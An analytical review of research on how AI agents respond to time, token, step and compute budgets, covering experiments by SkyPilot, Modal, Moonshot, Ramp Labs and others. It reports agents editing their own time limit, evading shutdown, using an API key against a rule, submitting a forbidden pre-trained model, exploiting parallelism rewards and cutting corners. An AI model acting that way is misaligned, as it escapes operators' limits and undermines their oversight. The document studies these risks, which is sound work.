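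Sakana AI said in its announcement that the system sometimes tried to increase its chance of success by modifying the script that ran it. But Chris Lu, the report's lead author, told the news site The Stack that he thought the system was just trying to fix problems as they came up. The developers had never told it about the two-hour limit on each experiment, and its attempt to get more time failed.

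Two years later, some of the developers described the case again in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behavior by AI systems. They report that the system tried to change the limit from two hours to four, and that such attempts were easy to spot and patch at the time.

Dharna and colleagues mention the case as an example of how a model can lie or cheat to achieve its goals. That description seems too strong if nobody had told the system that the limit was a rule. A program that stops after two hours can look like any other bug, and changing a number is an easier fix than speeding up the code. The case still shows that an agent may try to raise a limit because that is the easiest way to finish. The limit's unit probably mattered little, since the system could have tried the same thing with a cap on tokens or machine-hours.

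### Training an agent to stay within its allotment

If the incentive comes from the goal, developers could try to make keeping to the budget part of the goal. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained small language models to keep to a budget. In the main experiments, agents completed everyday digital tasks by writing code, with a budget of tokens, steps or calls to other software. At every turn, the agent saw its total budget and how much was left.

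Telling the agents about the budget was not enough to keep them within it. Before this training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts. It still complied poorly after being trained only to succeed at the tasks.

Lamb and colleagues then compared ways to penalize overspending. One gives no reward for any attempt that goes over budget, even a successful one. An agent that expects to fail within its budget then loses nothing by going over. Another gives a reward of −1 for going over, so that failing within the budget is better than succeeding outside it. The −1 rule generally produced the best compliance, but its rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for the zero-reward rule. No method produced perfect compliance in every setting.

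These results support the claim that a trained disposition can do something a budget alone can't. But the disposition is narrower than indifference to resources. On a harder set of tasks, success within budget rose with the agent's step limit, so a trained agent would still benefit from a higher limit. The agents also had no uncounted resources available in these experiments, and an agent that has learned to stay within its token budget may still be willing to use someone else's tokens.

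Clear instructions can help as well. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow it cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behavior in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. These models are now old, and stopping on request isn't quite the same as keeping to a budget. Still, the results suggest that an agent may resist a stop partly because its instructions don't make clear that the stop matters more than the task.

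### When a weaker incentive is weak enough

Even if every binding budget leaves some incentive, its size matters when acquiring resources is risky. Suppose an agent scores zero for one unit of work and gains a point each time its work doubles, so ten units are worth about 3.3 points. Suppose also that it scores zero if someone catches it using an outside machine. If the machine would add g points, using it is worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught is below

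g / (3.3 + g)

Under a ten-hour limit with p = 0.9, a second machine that is available immediately adds 0.86 points, so the agent should take it if the chance of getting caught is below about 21%. Under a cap of ten machine-hours, one hidden hour adds 0.14 points and is worth the risk only if that chance is below about 4%. A 10% chance of getting caught would therefore deter the agent in the second case but not in the first. This difference is the best reason to keep comparing budgets, even if none of them removes the drive. It doesn't matter when an outside resource is free and safe to take, because then even a tiny benefit is enough.

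A looser budget is a less convincing answer. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), which tests how well coding agents control robots, sets a token budget so high that no attempt reaches it, but a time limit still stops the agents, so more time could be useful to them. If a task is open-ended and the agent is persistent enough to keep improving its work, no finite budget is loose enough to remove the drive. A loose budget may work for agents that give up early, but only until someone replaces them with more persistent ones.

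Attempts to raise a limit will fail if the cutoff is automatic, the agent can't alter it, and nobody has the power to grant an exception. An extension would still be valuable, but the agent could do nothing to get one. The agent may still be able to get outside resources, though, and a firm limit gives it more reason to try than one it expects the operator to extend.

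## Do time limits lead agents to use more machines?

In theory, an agent with a deadline often has good reason to run more machines. Two companies have given agents many GPUs at once and described what the agents did, and several research groups have trained agents to finish sooner or to divide up their work. All of these agents had permission to use the extra machines or helpers.

### Sixteen GPUs and a five-minute clock

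SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on many machines, ran its experiment in 2026 with Claude Code. The task came from autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent edits a program that trains a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model then needs fewer bits, on average, to encode each byte of text it wasn't trained on. With one GPU, an agent tests about ten edits an hour.

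SkyPilot's agent had sixteen GPUs and ran about 90 experiments an hour. In eight hours it submitted around 910 experiments, about 700 of which gave valid results, and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974. Most of the improvement came from the first 200 or so experiments, which lowered the score to 0.981. Each of the last 200 improved it by less than 0.0001.

According to SkyPilot, a simulated search with one GPU took about 72 hours to reach the same best result, nine times as long as the agent with sixteen GPUs. At ten experiments an hour, 700 experiments take roughly that long, so the simulation seems to assume that an agent with one GPU would run the same number. A real agent might need fewer, because it could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, or more, because changing one thing at a time can miss settings that help only in combination. With sixteen GPUs, the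 agent usually tried ten to thirteen settings at once. In one five-minute round it tested six model widths and settled on one twice the original.

A ninefold speedup on sixteen machines corresponds to a p of about 0.95 in Amdahl's law, slightly above the 0.9 in the ten-hour example. The faster search also used more computation, 128 GPU-hours instead of 72. With a cap of 72 GPU-hours, an agent with one GPU could have finished, but the agent with sixteen would have had to stop after four and a half hours, before reaching its best result. If the simulation is about right, a compute cap would have made one GPU the better choice, even though sixteen were better under a time limit.

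The command that SkyPilot published for starting the agent tells it to run parallel experiments, so working in parallel wasn't the agent's own idea. SkyPilot also asked the agent to stay within sixteen GPUs, and it did. The whole run cost less than $300, including about $9 for Claude Code. SkyPilot has an interest in the result because its tools are for running many GPUs at once.

### Three faster chips

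The agent did come up with one strategy by itself. Thirteen of the sixteen GPUs were H100s and three were H200s, a faster chip with more memory. The mix depended on availability, and nobody told the agent that the speeds differed. After a few rounds, it noticed that the same settings scored about 0.005 better on some machines. It worked out that these were the H200s, which fit about 9% more training steps into five minutes, and concluded that the "real optimization contest is on H200". (The step times that SkyPilot reports, 263 and 283 milliseconds, imply closer to 8%.) It then began testing ten or more ideas at a time on the H100s and repeating the best two or three on the H200s.

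An improvement of 0.005 is slightly more than the agent got from its whole search over model widths. Each experiment was limited in minutes rather than training steps, so a faster chip let the agent do more useful work within the same limit. The same would have been true under a cap on machine-hours.

But the agent did more than exploit the gap. It noted that it should adjust its best results for the hardware, and the second round of tests revealed real differences. For example, one setting for the end of training sometimes won on the H100s but consistently lost on the H200s. The agent also used only the three H200s it had, and SkyPilot doesn't mention it trying to exchange H100s for more.

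### Forty GPUs and a longer timeout

Modal, a company that rents out GPUs, ran a similar test with Claude Code on Parameter Golf, an OpenAI competition to make the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes and runs on eight H100s in under ten minutes. In 15 hours the agent ran 113 experiments and used 238 GPU-hours. The competition limits the time and machines each submission can use, but Modal describes no such limits on the agent's search for a good one.

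The agent changed how many machines it used to suit the work. It began with a single GPU to check that everything ran. Then it tried about forty settings at once, which took 36 minutes instead of the three hours an eight-GPU workstation would have needed. Later it tested five full-size models at once on forty GPUs. The agent only had to change one parameter to go from one GPU to eight, and the machines started in seconds, so there was almost no setup delay that might discourage an agent from renting them.

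Then the agent reached a step that more machines couldn't speed up. Compressing the trained model took over 45 minutes because the code ran on a CPU instead of a GPU. The agent kept raising its own timeout, from 45 minutes to 60, then 90, then two hours, but every run still timed out. It spent five and a half hours and more than 60 GPU-hours this way, about a quarter of its total computation. After it rewrote the step to run on a GPU, the next experiment finished in 52 minutes, including training.

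Sakana AI's system had also tried to extend a time limit instead of speeding up its code. Modal's agent was allowed to change its timeout, but a limit that an agent can raise at will gives it little reason to look for a better method. Under a fixed limit, Modal's agent might have done the rewrite hours earlier.

During the delay, the agent ran only one or two experiments at a time, since more GPUs wouldn't have helped. When the last round of tuning brought no improvement, it shut down all its GPUs and stopped.

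### Paying an agent to use helpers

An agent may also use many helpers because its developer trained it to. It is hard to know whether this is true of Claude Code. According to Zhang's (2026) survey of research on training teams of agents, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their programming agents work in parallel but not whether they trained those agents to coordinate.

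The survey treats Kimi K2.5 as the clearest public example of a model that learned to coordinate through training. As *Kimi K2.5* explains, Moonshot trained only the main agent, which hands out the work, and kept the subagents fixed. The main agent's reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × parallelism + λ₂ × finished subtasks + task result

The first part rewards the agent for starting subagents, the second rewards it when the subagents complete their assigned work, and the third depends on how well the agent did the task. The weights on the first two parts, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the task result counts.

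The first part, a reward for starting subagents, keeps the agent from always working alone but is easy to exploit. Suppose solving the task is worth 1 point and starting ten subagents is worth 0.2. An agent that sees no sensible way to divide the task can still gain 0.2 points by starting ten subagents that do nothing useful.

Moonshot calls this "spurious parallelism" and added the reward for finished subtasks to prevent it. An agent could probably exploit that reward too, by assigning tasks so easy that its subagents always finish them. Once the weights on both rewards reach zero, neither strategy increases the agent's reward.

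The limit on critical steps gives the agent a reason to use subagents even after these rewards are gone. Only the slowest subagent at each stage counts toward the limit, so an extra one that takes no longer than the others adds to the total work but not to the critical steps. The limit therefore neither encourages nor discourages starting such a subagent when it is useless.

Moonshot encouraged parallel work in other ways. It wrote training tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, such as searches across many independent sources. According to the description of the tool for assigning work in the published tests, the agent could launch several subagents at once "whenever possible, to maximize performance". These other influences make it hard to tell how much of the result came from the limit on critical steps.

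### Speed and total work in Kimi K2.5

Parallel work increased gradually during training. In a test of broad web searches, the trained system reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, with a larger advantage at higher target scores. When the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time went from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference value, while the time with subagents stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that value.

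The system also scored better. On BrowseComp, a test that involves finding obscure facts online, using subagents raised the score from 60.6% to 78.4%.

Moonshot's announcement of *Kimi K2.5* gives the same factor of 3 to 4.5 as a reduction in critical steps, so it may come from counting steps rather than timing the system. The announcement also reports that running time fell by 80% in internal tests, which would make the system five times as fast.

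There is less information about total work. The announcement gives maximums of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls per task for the system, but no figure for a single agent to compare them with. K2.6, a later version, can use up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, according to Zhang's survey.

In Moonshot's tests, each subagent had its own allowance of 50 or 100 steps, and the published settings include no limit on total steps. The main agent could therefore get another 50 or 100 steps of work by starting another subagent. Docker's agent tool avoids this by making all subagents share one allowance.

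*Kimi K2.5* describes how Moonshot trained a single model's reasoning by alternating between periods with a token budget and periods without one. During the budgeted periods, once the model was getting a problem right often enough, a correct answer that went over budget earned no reward. The model then wrote 25–30% fewer tokens with almost no loss in performance, partly by checking its work less often. The limit on critical steps, by contrast, encouraged the model to use more agents.

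However, using more agents doesn't always save more time. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as main agents, each with the same software and the same choice of subagents. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time compared with doing the same work in sequence. Kimi K2.5's training may have taught it to start more subagents than it needs, though the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

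### A penalty on the critical path

*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of rewarding speed more cleanly, by adding a penalty for slowness while keeping the other rewards the same. The paper trains a small language model to split its reasoning about math problems into branches that run at the same time. Some branches handle separate parts of a problem, and others try competing approaches. The branches are text rather than machines, but the trade-off between elapsed time and total work is similar.

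In simplified form, the reward for a correct answer is

reward = −1 + 2 × (1 − αt + βb + bonus)

and a wrong answer gets −1. Here t is how much longer the critical path is than average, in standard deviations, and b is the same measure for the share of tokens in one kind of branch. With α at 0.1, a correct answer loses 0.2 points if its critical path is one standard deviation longer than average.

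The bonus grows with the share of tokens outside the critical path, up to a maximum. Both b and the bonus have the same weakness as Moonshot's reward for starting subagents, because a useless branch increases them. But the model benefits only if it gets the answer right.

Zhang and colleagues tried six versions of the reward for branching, each with and without the penalty. The critical path averaged 13,200 tokens before this training. Afterward, it averaged 13,800 to 15,600 tokens without the penalty and 12,100 to 13,400 with it. In all six versions, the penalty shortened the path and lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points.

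With the penalty, the share of problems on which the model used branches fell in four of the six versions, which is evidence against the idea that a reward for speed makes a model do more in parallel. Total tokens seem to have fallen as well, so the model apparently responded to the penalty partly by thinking less. A rough total, calculated by multiplying the critical path by the reported speedup, was lower with the penalty in all six versions. In one of them it fell from about 29,000 tokens to 21,000.

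Without the penalty, the rewards for branching had the opposite effect, raising the rough total from about 18,000 tokens before training to between 22,000 and 29,000. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and a small model doing math may not behave like an agent that runs machines. Still, the results suggest that rewarding a model for working in parallel increases its total work more reliably than penalizing it for being slow.

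Parallel work helps most when time is short. Zhang and colleagues also tested models with a limit on the critical path, using problems from a 2024 math competition. When the limit was 2,048 tokens, a model rewarded for working on separate parts in parallel solved 34.7% of the problems, compared with 16.8% for the model before this training. At 24,576 tokens, the gap was much smaller, 75.7% to 70.2%. This fits the idea that a time limit creates less incentive to work in parallel as it becomes looser.

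A shorter critical path saves slightly less real time than one would expect from the token counts. On the hardest of these problems, the model wrote 1.73 times as many tokens as were on the critical path, but running the branches in parallel made it only 1.47 times as fast, cutting the average time from 716 seconds to 487.

### Rewarding only the right answer

Agents can also learn to work in parallel without any reward for speed. *From Delegation to Coordination* (November 2026) describes a method that trains research agents by rewarding only a correct final answer. It measures the critical path but doesn't reward shortening it. During training, another model labels each subagent's report helpful, harmful or neutral. A subagent with a helpful report isn't penalized when the team fails, and one with a harmful report gets no credit when the team succeeds.

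In one example, the trained agent had to identify a 1980s cricket match from several clues and add up its extras (runs not scored off the bat). The main agent narrowed the search to five matches and gave each one to a separate subagent. Four of the matches didn't fit. A sixth subagent would have had nothing to check, however short the deadline, because all five matches were already assigned.

With this method, the critical path on BrowseComp fell from about 403 steps per question to 244, while accuracy rose from 72.5% to 73.5%. When every subagent got the same credit for the team's result, the critical path was 323 steps and accuracy was 71.0%. The ratio of total steps to critical steps rose from 1.35 to 1.71, so more of the work happened in parallel. The ratio had been 1.69 before an earlier round of training, but at that point subagents didn't improve the model's accuracy. Multiplying the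 critical path by the ratio suggests that total steps also fell, from about 545 per question to 418. An increase in parallel work therefore doesn't by itself show that time pressure caused it.

The ratio can also rise without any benefit. It is about 1.6 in the earlier example, where one subagent takes 25 steps and three others take five each. Adding five subagents that repeat the same short searches would raise it to about 2.5, but the work would finish no sooner. A developer could avoid rewarding these useless subagents by rewarding a shorter critical path instead of a higher ratio.

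Leaving speed out of the reward has a drawback too. In the training batches, the critical path grew quickly when only the main agent learned, averaging about 296 steps after 30 updates, and when all subagents got the same credit, averaging about 226. The new method's critical path averaged 132 steps at that point, but it also began to grow faster after about 50 updates, with no lasting gain in accuracy. If the reward doesn't penalize extra steps, an agent may take more of them even when they don't help.

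Developers could also train agents directly on when to stop, but this seems rare. Zhang's survey found no explicit method for doing so among the 84 works it had collected by May 2026.

### Machines that nobody granted

SkyPilot's experiment comes closest to testing whether an agent would take more machines than it was given. The agent could start GPUs by itself, and SkyPilot asked it to use no more than sixteen. It complied, but it had little to gain from exceeding the limit. With p at about 0.95, a seventeenth GPU would have let it do only about 3% more work, and by the end, more experiments hardly improved the score.

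An agent with one GPU would have a much stronger incentive, because a second would let it do about 90% more. To test whether a time limit leads agents to take machines without permission, researchers could give an agent one GPU, with a limit of ten hours in some runs and ten GPU-hours in others, and leave a second GPU within reach but outside its allotment. If the agent used the second GPU more often under the time limit, that would be good evidence that the kind of budget matters. None of these experiments did this, and an agent's willingness to run forty GPUs it was allowed to use is weak evidence about whether it would take one without permission.

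## Does work move to whatever a compute, token or step cap leaves uncounted?

Two of the agents that Rank and colleagues tested took something without permission. One used a paid model for a purpose its instructions ruled out, and the other submitted a model that someone else had already finished. Both relied on computation done elsewhere, which the budget didn't cover.

### A key and a finished model

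The agent on GPT-5.1 Codex Max was training a four-billion-parameter model to do creative writing. After hours of training had produced garbled text, the agent considered having GPT-4o mini write 200 to 500 training examples in several languages. It ran a program that called GPT-4o mini, using its OpenAI key to generate training data despite a rule against doing so.

GPT-4o mini ran on OpenAI's computers, so using it for this job meant using outside compute. Its answers also gave the job some of the benefit of the model's training, which presumably took far more than ten hours on one processor.

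Rank and colleagues report that the rule made the practice much less common, so agents seem to have used the key more freely when nothing forbade it. This is weak evidence about budgets, because better training data would help an agent however much time it had.

The agent on Kimi K2.5 had to train the raw version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model whose developer also publishes a version that already follows instructions. The rules forbade downloading that version. After all its own attempts produced "garbage output", the agent submitted the forbidden version anyway and explained why in a comment in its script.

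The most valuable thing outside the allotment was finished work. Developers typically spend thousands of GPU-hours on this kind of finishing, according to Rank and colleagues, and an agent can download the result in minutes. The finished versions average 51.1% on the researchers' score. Agents on Kimi K2.5 averaged 10.3%, and the best agent in the version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, reached 27.9%. A second H100 would probably have added only a few points, since extending the time limit from one hour to ten raised scores from about 10–12% to 17–20% for the two agents the researchers tested with different limits.

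The risk of getting caught did little to change that. When an automated judge flagged a run, Rank and colleagues gave it the untrained model's score, which averages 7.5%. On average, submitting the finished model would still score higher than Kimi K2.5's usual result unless the chance of detection was above about 94%. The instructions didn't mention a judge, though, and nothing suggests that the agent made this calculation.

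Another agent, running on Claude, noticed that the finished version of Qwen3-1.7B was good at the task, but it reread its instructions and went back to the raw version. In early trials with simpler instructions, Claude had also downloaded a finished model, so clear rules seem to help.

### What the two cases can't settle

Each of these happened once. In the main comparison, Rank and colleagues ran the Kimi K2.5 agent 28 times and the Codex Max agent 84 times, although only two of the seven tests used an OpenAI model as a grader. The judge may have missed other cases, because its instructions cover test questions and forbidden models but not the key.

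The agent on Codex Max may have lost track of its rule. The agent on Kimi K2.5 is less likely to have done so, because its script distinguishes between the raw model and the finished one.

The bigger problem is that a limit of ten hours on one H100 fixes time and hardware together, so nobody can tell whether these agents were short of hours or of machine-hours. They may have been short of neither, because both had training runs that produced garbage, which more time or compute might not have fixed.

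The finished model would still have been attractive under a different kind of budget. Its training was already done, so neither a time limit nor a compute cap counts the hours that went into it, and downloading it takes only a few tokens. The two cases show that agents sometimes import outside work when their own fails, but not that a compute cap makes this more likely than a time limit does.

Agents also used outside computation in ways the rules allowed. While training a model to give health advice, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 wrote some of the training examples itself, including the question "I've been having headaches for the past few days." A cap on H100 hours wouldn't count the computation used to write them. In the run on programming exercises, Opus 4.5's tokens cost $4.62, compared with roughly $25 for the H100.

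Where such work goes should depend on which resource is capped. An agent with few H100 hours but no token cap has reason to write the examples with its own large model. If tokens are scarce and H100 time is uncapped, it has reason to download a smaller model and use that instead.

### Packing more calls into a step

The evidence on step caps is cleaner because Lamb and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford varied the budget while keeping the tasks and training method the same. Most of their experiments use AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The agent writes a block of code that calls the apps, sees the results, then writes the next block.

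The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each kind of budget. Each budget leaves something uncounted, and the instructions usually told the agent what that was.

| Budget | What it counts | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Each block of code that the agent sends | Thinking, and any number of calls within a block |
| Calls | Each call to an app, including looking up its documentation | Thinking, ordinary code and extra turns |
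| Tokens | Everything the model writes, including its reasoning | The task description and the apps' replies |

In ordinary training, the agent earns 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, regardless of the resources it uses. Besides the rule that gives no reward for going over budget, Lamb and colleagues tried penalties that depend on how far over the agent goes. One lowers the reward smoothly, so a success at 10% over budget earns about 0.90 and a success at twice the budget earns about 0.24. Another has two parts, each subtracting up to 0.5. The first applies whenever the agent goes over budget and grows if it does so in more than 5% of attempts. The second depends on how far over it goes. None of these rules penalizes work that the budget doesn't count.

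After training with these three rewards, the larger model made about 1.9 calls per step when it had ten steps and 1.5 to 1.6 when it had 32. After ordinary training, it made about 1.0 with any budget. At 1.9 calls per step, it could make 19 calls in ten steps instead of ten. The model therefore put more work into each counted step after training with the three rewards, especially when it had fewer steps.

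Comparison with ordinary training overstates the effect. With fifteen steps, the model made about 1.45 calls per step before any of this training and 1.6 to 1.8 after training with a budget penalty. Much of the gap between the two kinds of training arises because ordinary training taught the model to stop combining calls.

The averages also include only the attempts that stayed within budget. Attempts that combine many calls are more likely to finish within ten steps, so this selection could produce some of the increase. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the model with ordinary training stayed at about one call per step under the same selection.

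The instructions also advised combining calls and warned that one call per step "wastes budget". The model with ordinary training received the same advice and hardly followed it, so the advice wasn't enough without a reward for staying within budget. Lamb and colleagues didn't test the reward without the advice, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

Work moves to an uncounted resource only if that resource can replace the counted one. Under the cap on calls, the number of calls rose sharply with the difficulty of the task but changed little with the size of the allowance. The cap didn't count thinking or ordinary code, but neither can replace reading a message that the agent hasn't seen. Under the cap on steps, a separate limit on thinking, 768 tokens for the larger model, left little room to replace steps with longer thought.

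A second set of tasks, in which an agent moves around a grid of rooms, shows that combining work can have drawbacks. One turn can include several moves, but the agent sees nothing until the last move ends, and one unrecognized move cancels them all. In one example, the agent had seven turns to open two doors. It planned its route, sent seven moves in a single turn and finished in four turns.

None of these experiments gave the agent access to outside resources. Combining calls used the same simulated apps in fewer model turns, so it didn't add to the agent's resource footprint. The agent had learned to do work that went uncounted, like the code in *CUDA-L1* that ran where the timer didn't measure, but here the instructions had pointed out this option and the researchers wanted the agent to use it.

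### Letting a program read the data

A token cap gives an agent a reason to have programs handle data that its model would otherwise read. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes an agent checking which members of a twenty-person team overspent their travel budgets. If the model requests each person's expenses directly, more than 2,000 items enter its context, and it has to add them up itself. If it writes a program that fetches the items and compares each person's total with their budget, it sees only the two or three people who went over.

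In Anthropic's internal tests on complex research tasks, calling tools from programs in this way cut average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. In another Anthropic example, use falls from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but there the agent has access to a great many tools and reads only the descriptions it needs. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) reports 53% less token overhead on identical tasks with 38 tools, and the savings grew with the number of tools.

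Whether calling tools from code saves tokens depends on which tokens the cap counts. In a comparison by the analyst site AIMultiple, an agent on GPT-4.1 that called its tools from code read 165,000 tokens, compared with 771,000 for direct calls, but wrote 2.2 times as many tokens because it had to write the programs. This reduced its total use by 77%, but would have more than doubled its use under a cap that counts only what the model writes, like the one in AppWorld. An agent with that kind of cap has reason to call tools directly and let the replies accumulate in its input.

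Most of this shifting is harmless and saves computation. Suppose an agent has to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one service to another. Anthropic estimates that this could take an extra 50,000 tokens if the text passes through the model. A model with 70 billion parameters would do about 7 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations just to read them, whereas a program can copy the file with almost none. The token count leaves out the program's work, but the agent's total computation falls.

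Running code doesn't always reduce the total, though, since an agent can use very few tokens to start a month of training. Anthropic warns that agent-written code needs isolation, monitoring and resource limits. Those limits have to cover the resource use that the token cap doesn't count.

These savings came from developers giving agents a way to call tools from code, not from agents responding to a token cap. The figures therefore show how large the incentive is, but not how agents react to it. Sonthalia and colleagues did set a token cap, which pushed agents to leave most of the work to programs and small models, but the researchers had designed the task to require this.

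### Notes that cost more than they save

An agent can also keep information in files and read it only when needed. Suppose it has a 50,000-token document in its context and fifty turns to go. If the cap counts every rereading in full, the document will use 2.5 million tokens. A 1,000-token summary would use 50,000, plus the tokens needed to write it.

Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, saw a model do this without being asked. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model often wrote summaries and notes to files, both for the user and for itself, and did so more as it neared the end of its context window, the most text a model can take in at once.

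The model sometimes used more tokens writing summaries than solving the problem. An agent that did this under a cap on total tokens would run out sooner. When Cognition relied on the model's notes instead of its own system for condensing old text, performance fell because the notes left out important details.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also cut corners or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to estimate that its context window was nearly full. Cognition found that it behaved normally with a million-token window, even when limited to using 200,000 tokens. So part of its behavior depended on its estimate of the remaining room, although Cognition doesn't report whether it also wrote fewer notes with the larger window. A context window differs from a token cap because an agent can clear old text from the window and continue, but it can't get back tokens it has already used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also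 an old model by now.

Counting each token only once removes most of the reason to store things in files, because a long document then uses the same amount of the budget whether it stays in the context for one turn or fifty. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that counts this way, showing the model a countdown of its remaining tokens that falls when the model writes something or receives a new result. In Anthropic's example of a security check with a budget of 100,000 tokens, the agent's requests contain about 20,800 input tokens over three turns, many of them repeated. The countdown falls by 19,000, including everything the model wrote.

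This countdown can also miss usage. If the operator's software replaces earlier turns with a summary, Anthropic's server has no record of how much the agent has used, so the countdown restarts from the full budget unless the software passes on the remaining amount. An agent that filled its window faster would then get a new allowance sooner. Because the budget is only advisory, the restart affects the agent's estimate of what it has left, and an operator who needs a firm limit has to enforce one separately.

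Token pressure might also lead a model to do more of its reasoning without writing it down, but Wang and colleagues, in a November 2026 OpenAI study, tie that ability mainly to better pretraining.

### Subagents on a separate count

Subagents can increase the footprint much more than notes or short programs do. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's engineering posts, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a report of only 1,000 to 2,000, which keeps the main agent's text short.

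If the cap covers only the main agent, nearly all of the work it delegates to subagents is uncounted. Suppose the main agent has 100,000 tokens and uses half of them to read reports of 1,500 tokens each. It can read one report from each of 33 subagents. If each subagent uses 50,000 tokens, the total is 1.65 million, more than sixteen times the cap.

An operator could create such a cap by accident. In Anthropic's software for building agents, the "usage" field counts only the main agent's tokens, and Anthropic warns that it undercounts once the agent starts subagents. A separate breakdown by model includes the subagents' tokens. A program that stopped the agent when "usage" reached a million tokens would give the agent a good reason to delegate as much as possible.

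Delegating can improve results enough to justify the extra tokens. *Common Strategies for Context Management*, a guide to designing agents, reports that Anthropic's research system, which runs subagents in parallel, did 90.2% better than a single agent on an internal test. It also used about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat. That comparison overstates how many tokens the subagents add, since a single agent doing research would also use more than a chat. Subagents still probably raise the total, whereas the expenses program lowers it. Like the agents with sixteen or forty GPUs, these had permission to use the extra help, so the system shows how much work a partial count can miss, but not whether an agent would exploit the omission.

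To tell whether an agent has saved resources or used more overall, an operator has to add up what all the agents and programs used, including what the cap doesn't count. An agent that combines two calls in one step saves a turn but makes the same number of calls. Thirty-three subagents that each read the same long document use far more computation than one agent that reads it once, even if the main agent's count is lower.

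Anthropic also offers a cap that covers subagents. In *Budgets*, a guide to setting a spending limit on a whole session, Avilla (2026) writes that "an unattended agent has no natural stopping point on cost." The platform adds up the token cost of every thread, so work moved from the main agent to a subagent still counts toward the limit.

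## Do present agents respond to budgets at all?

A spending limit on a whole session stops an agent even if the agent ignores it, but an incentive to acquire more resources can change an agent's behavior only if the agent notices it is running short and considers getting more. Several recent experiments suggest that many agents do neither.

### A token counter in the prompt

Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes the clearest case. Ramp gave an agent running on GPT-5.4 a set of real programming problems, with a budget of 50,000 tokens for each. The prompt showed how many tokens the agent had used and how many remained, and warned that going over the budget would end the run and fail the task.

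Agents on several families of models never mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages. Success rates, spending and the number of turns hardly changed either. The researchers then told the agents that their score would fall as they used more tokens, but this made no visible difference. Finally, they added a tool for requesting a bigger budget, and no agent used it in more than 5,000 turns.

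The agents sometimes needed more tokens than they had. For a later test, Ramp Labs collected 100 runs that had reached the limit, half of which would have succeeded with a bigger budget. If the runs with the request tool were at all similar, a single request could often have turned a failure into a success. The agents were allowed to ask, and asking had almost no downside. An agent that always took the action with the best expected score would have asked whenever it ran short.

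In the next version, when the agent reached its limit, it had to either extend the budget and continue or end the run. It chose to extend 97% of the time when the instructions made extension the default, and 79% of the time when they presented both options neutrally. In the other 21% of cases under the neutral wording, it turned down free tokens and gave up its chance of finishing. The agent gave coherent reasons, but they followed the wording of the prompt more than the state of the work. An extension was worth the same under both wordings, so the 18-point difference can't have come from the incentive to acquire resources.

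Ramp Labs also tried leaving the decision to a separate model, which was given the task and a summary of the agent's activity but not the agent's opinion of its own progress. Approving an extension earned 1 point if the agent then succeeded and 0 if it failed, while refusing always earned half a point. The model therefore had to judge whether success was more likely than not. Six models made the right decision on between 49% and 67% of the 100 runs, when always refusing would have scored 50%. When given the true probability of success, all six were right every time.

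When GPT-5.4 Mini was given a short recommendation from "a colleague", it was right 98% of the time if the advice was good and 6% if it was bad. An operator who lets a model like this approve extensions has a soft budget, at least if the agent can message the model. The agents in this experiment never asked for more, but one that did might easily persuade the approver.

### Money and hours left over

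In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much larger budgets. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, then asked researchers who wrote the papers to review the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model's tokens, credits for renting GPUs, and web access. It could check its tokens, outside computation and remaining time at any time, and often did.

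One agent used just over a third of its token budget and the other about 40%, although the researchers had encouraged them to use what remained. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing subagent had rejected the paper. Human reviewers rejected both papers, so both agents stopped before their work was good enough.

They also settled on their approaches too early. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge time because they learn from human writing but work at a very different speed. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but these agents didn't seem to realize this.

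The six days include a 24-hour extension. The researchers granted it after the agents submitted drafts they had rated as weak rejects themselves, along with lists of what they would do with more time. One agent used part of the extension to run a nine-hour experiment on three GPUs, but the experiment failed. So the agents used the extra time, even though they had left money unspent.

These runs are weaker evidence against an incentive to acquire resources than they may seem, because an agent with $1,800 left had no reason to look for more tokens. Kirgis and colleagues also doubt that more time would have helped, because the main faults were poor choices of data and experiments. The agents that Ramp Labs tested provide better evidence, since some of them ran short and still didn't ask for more.

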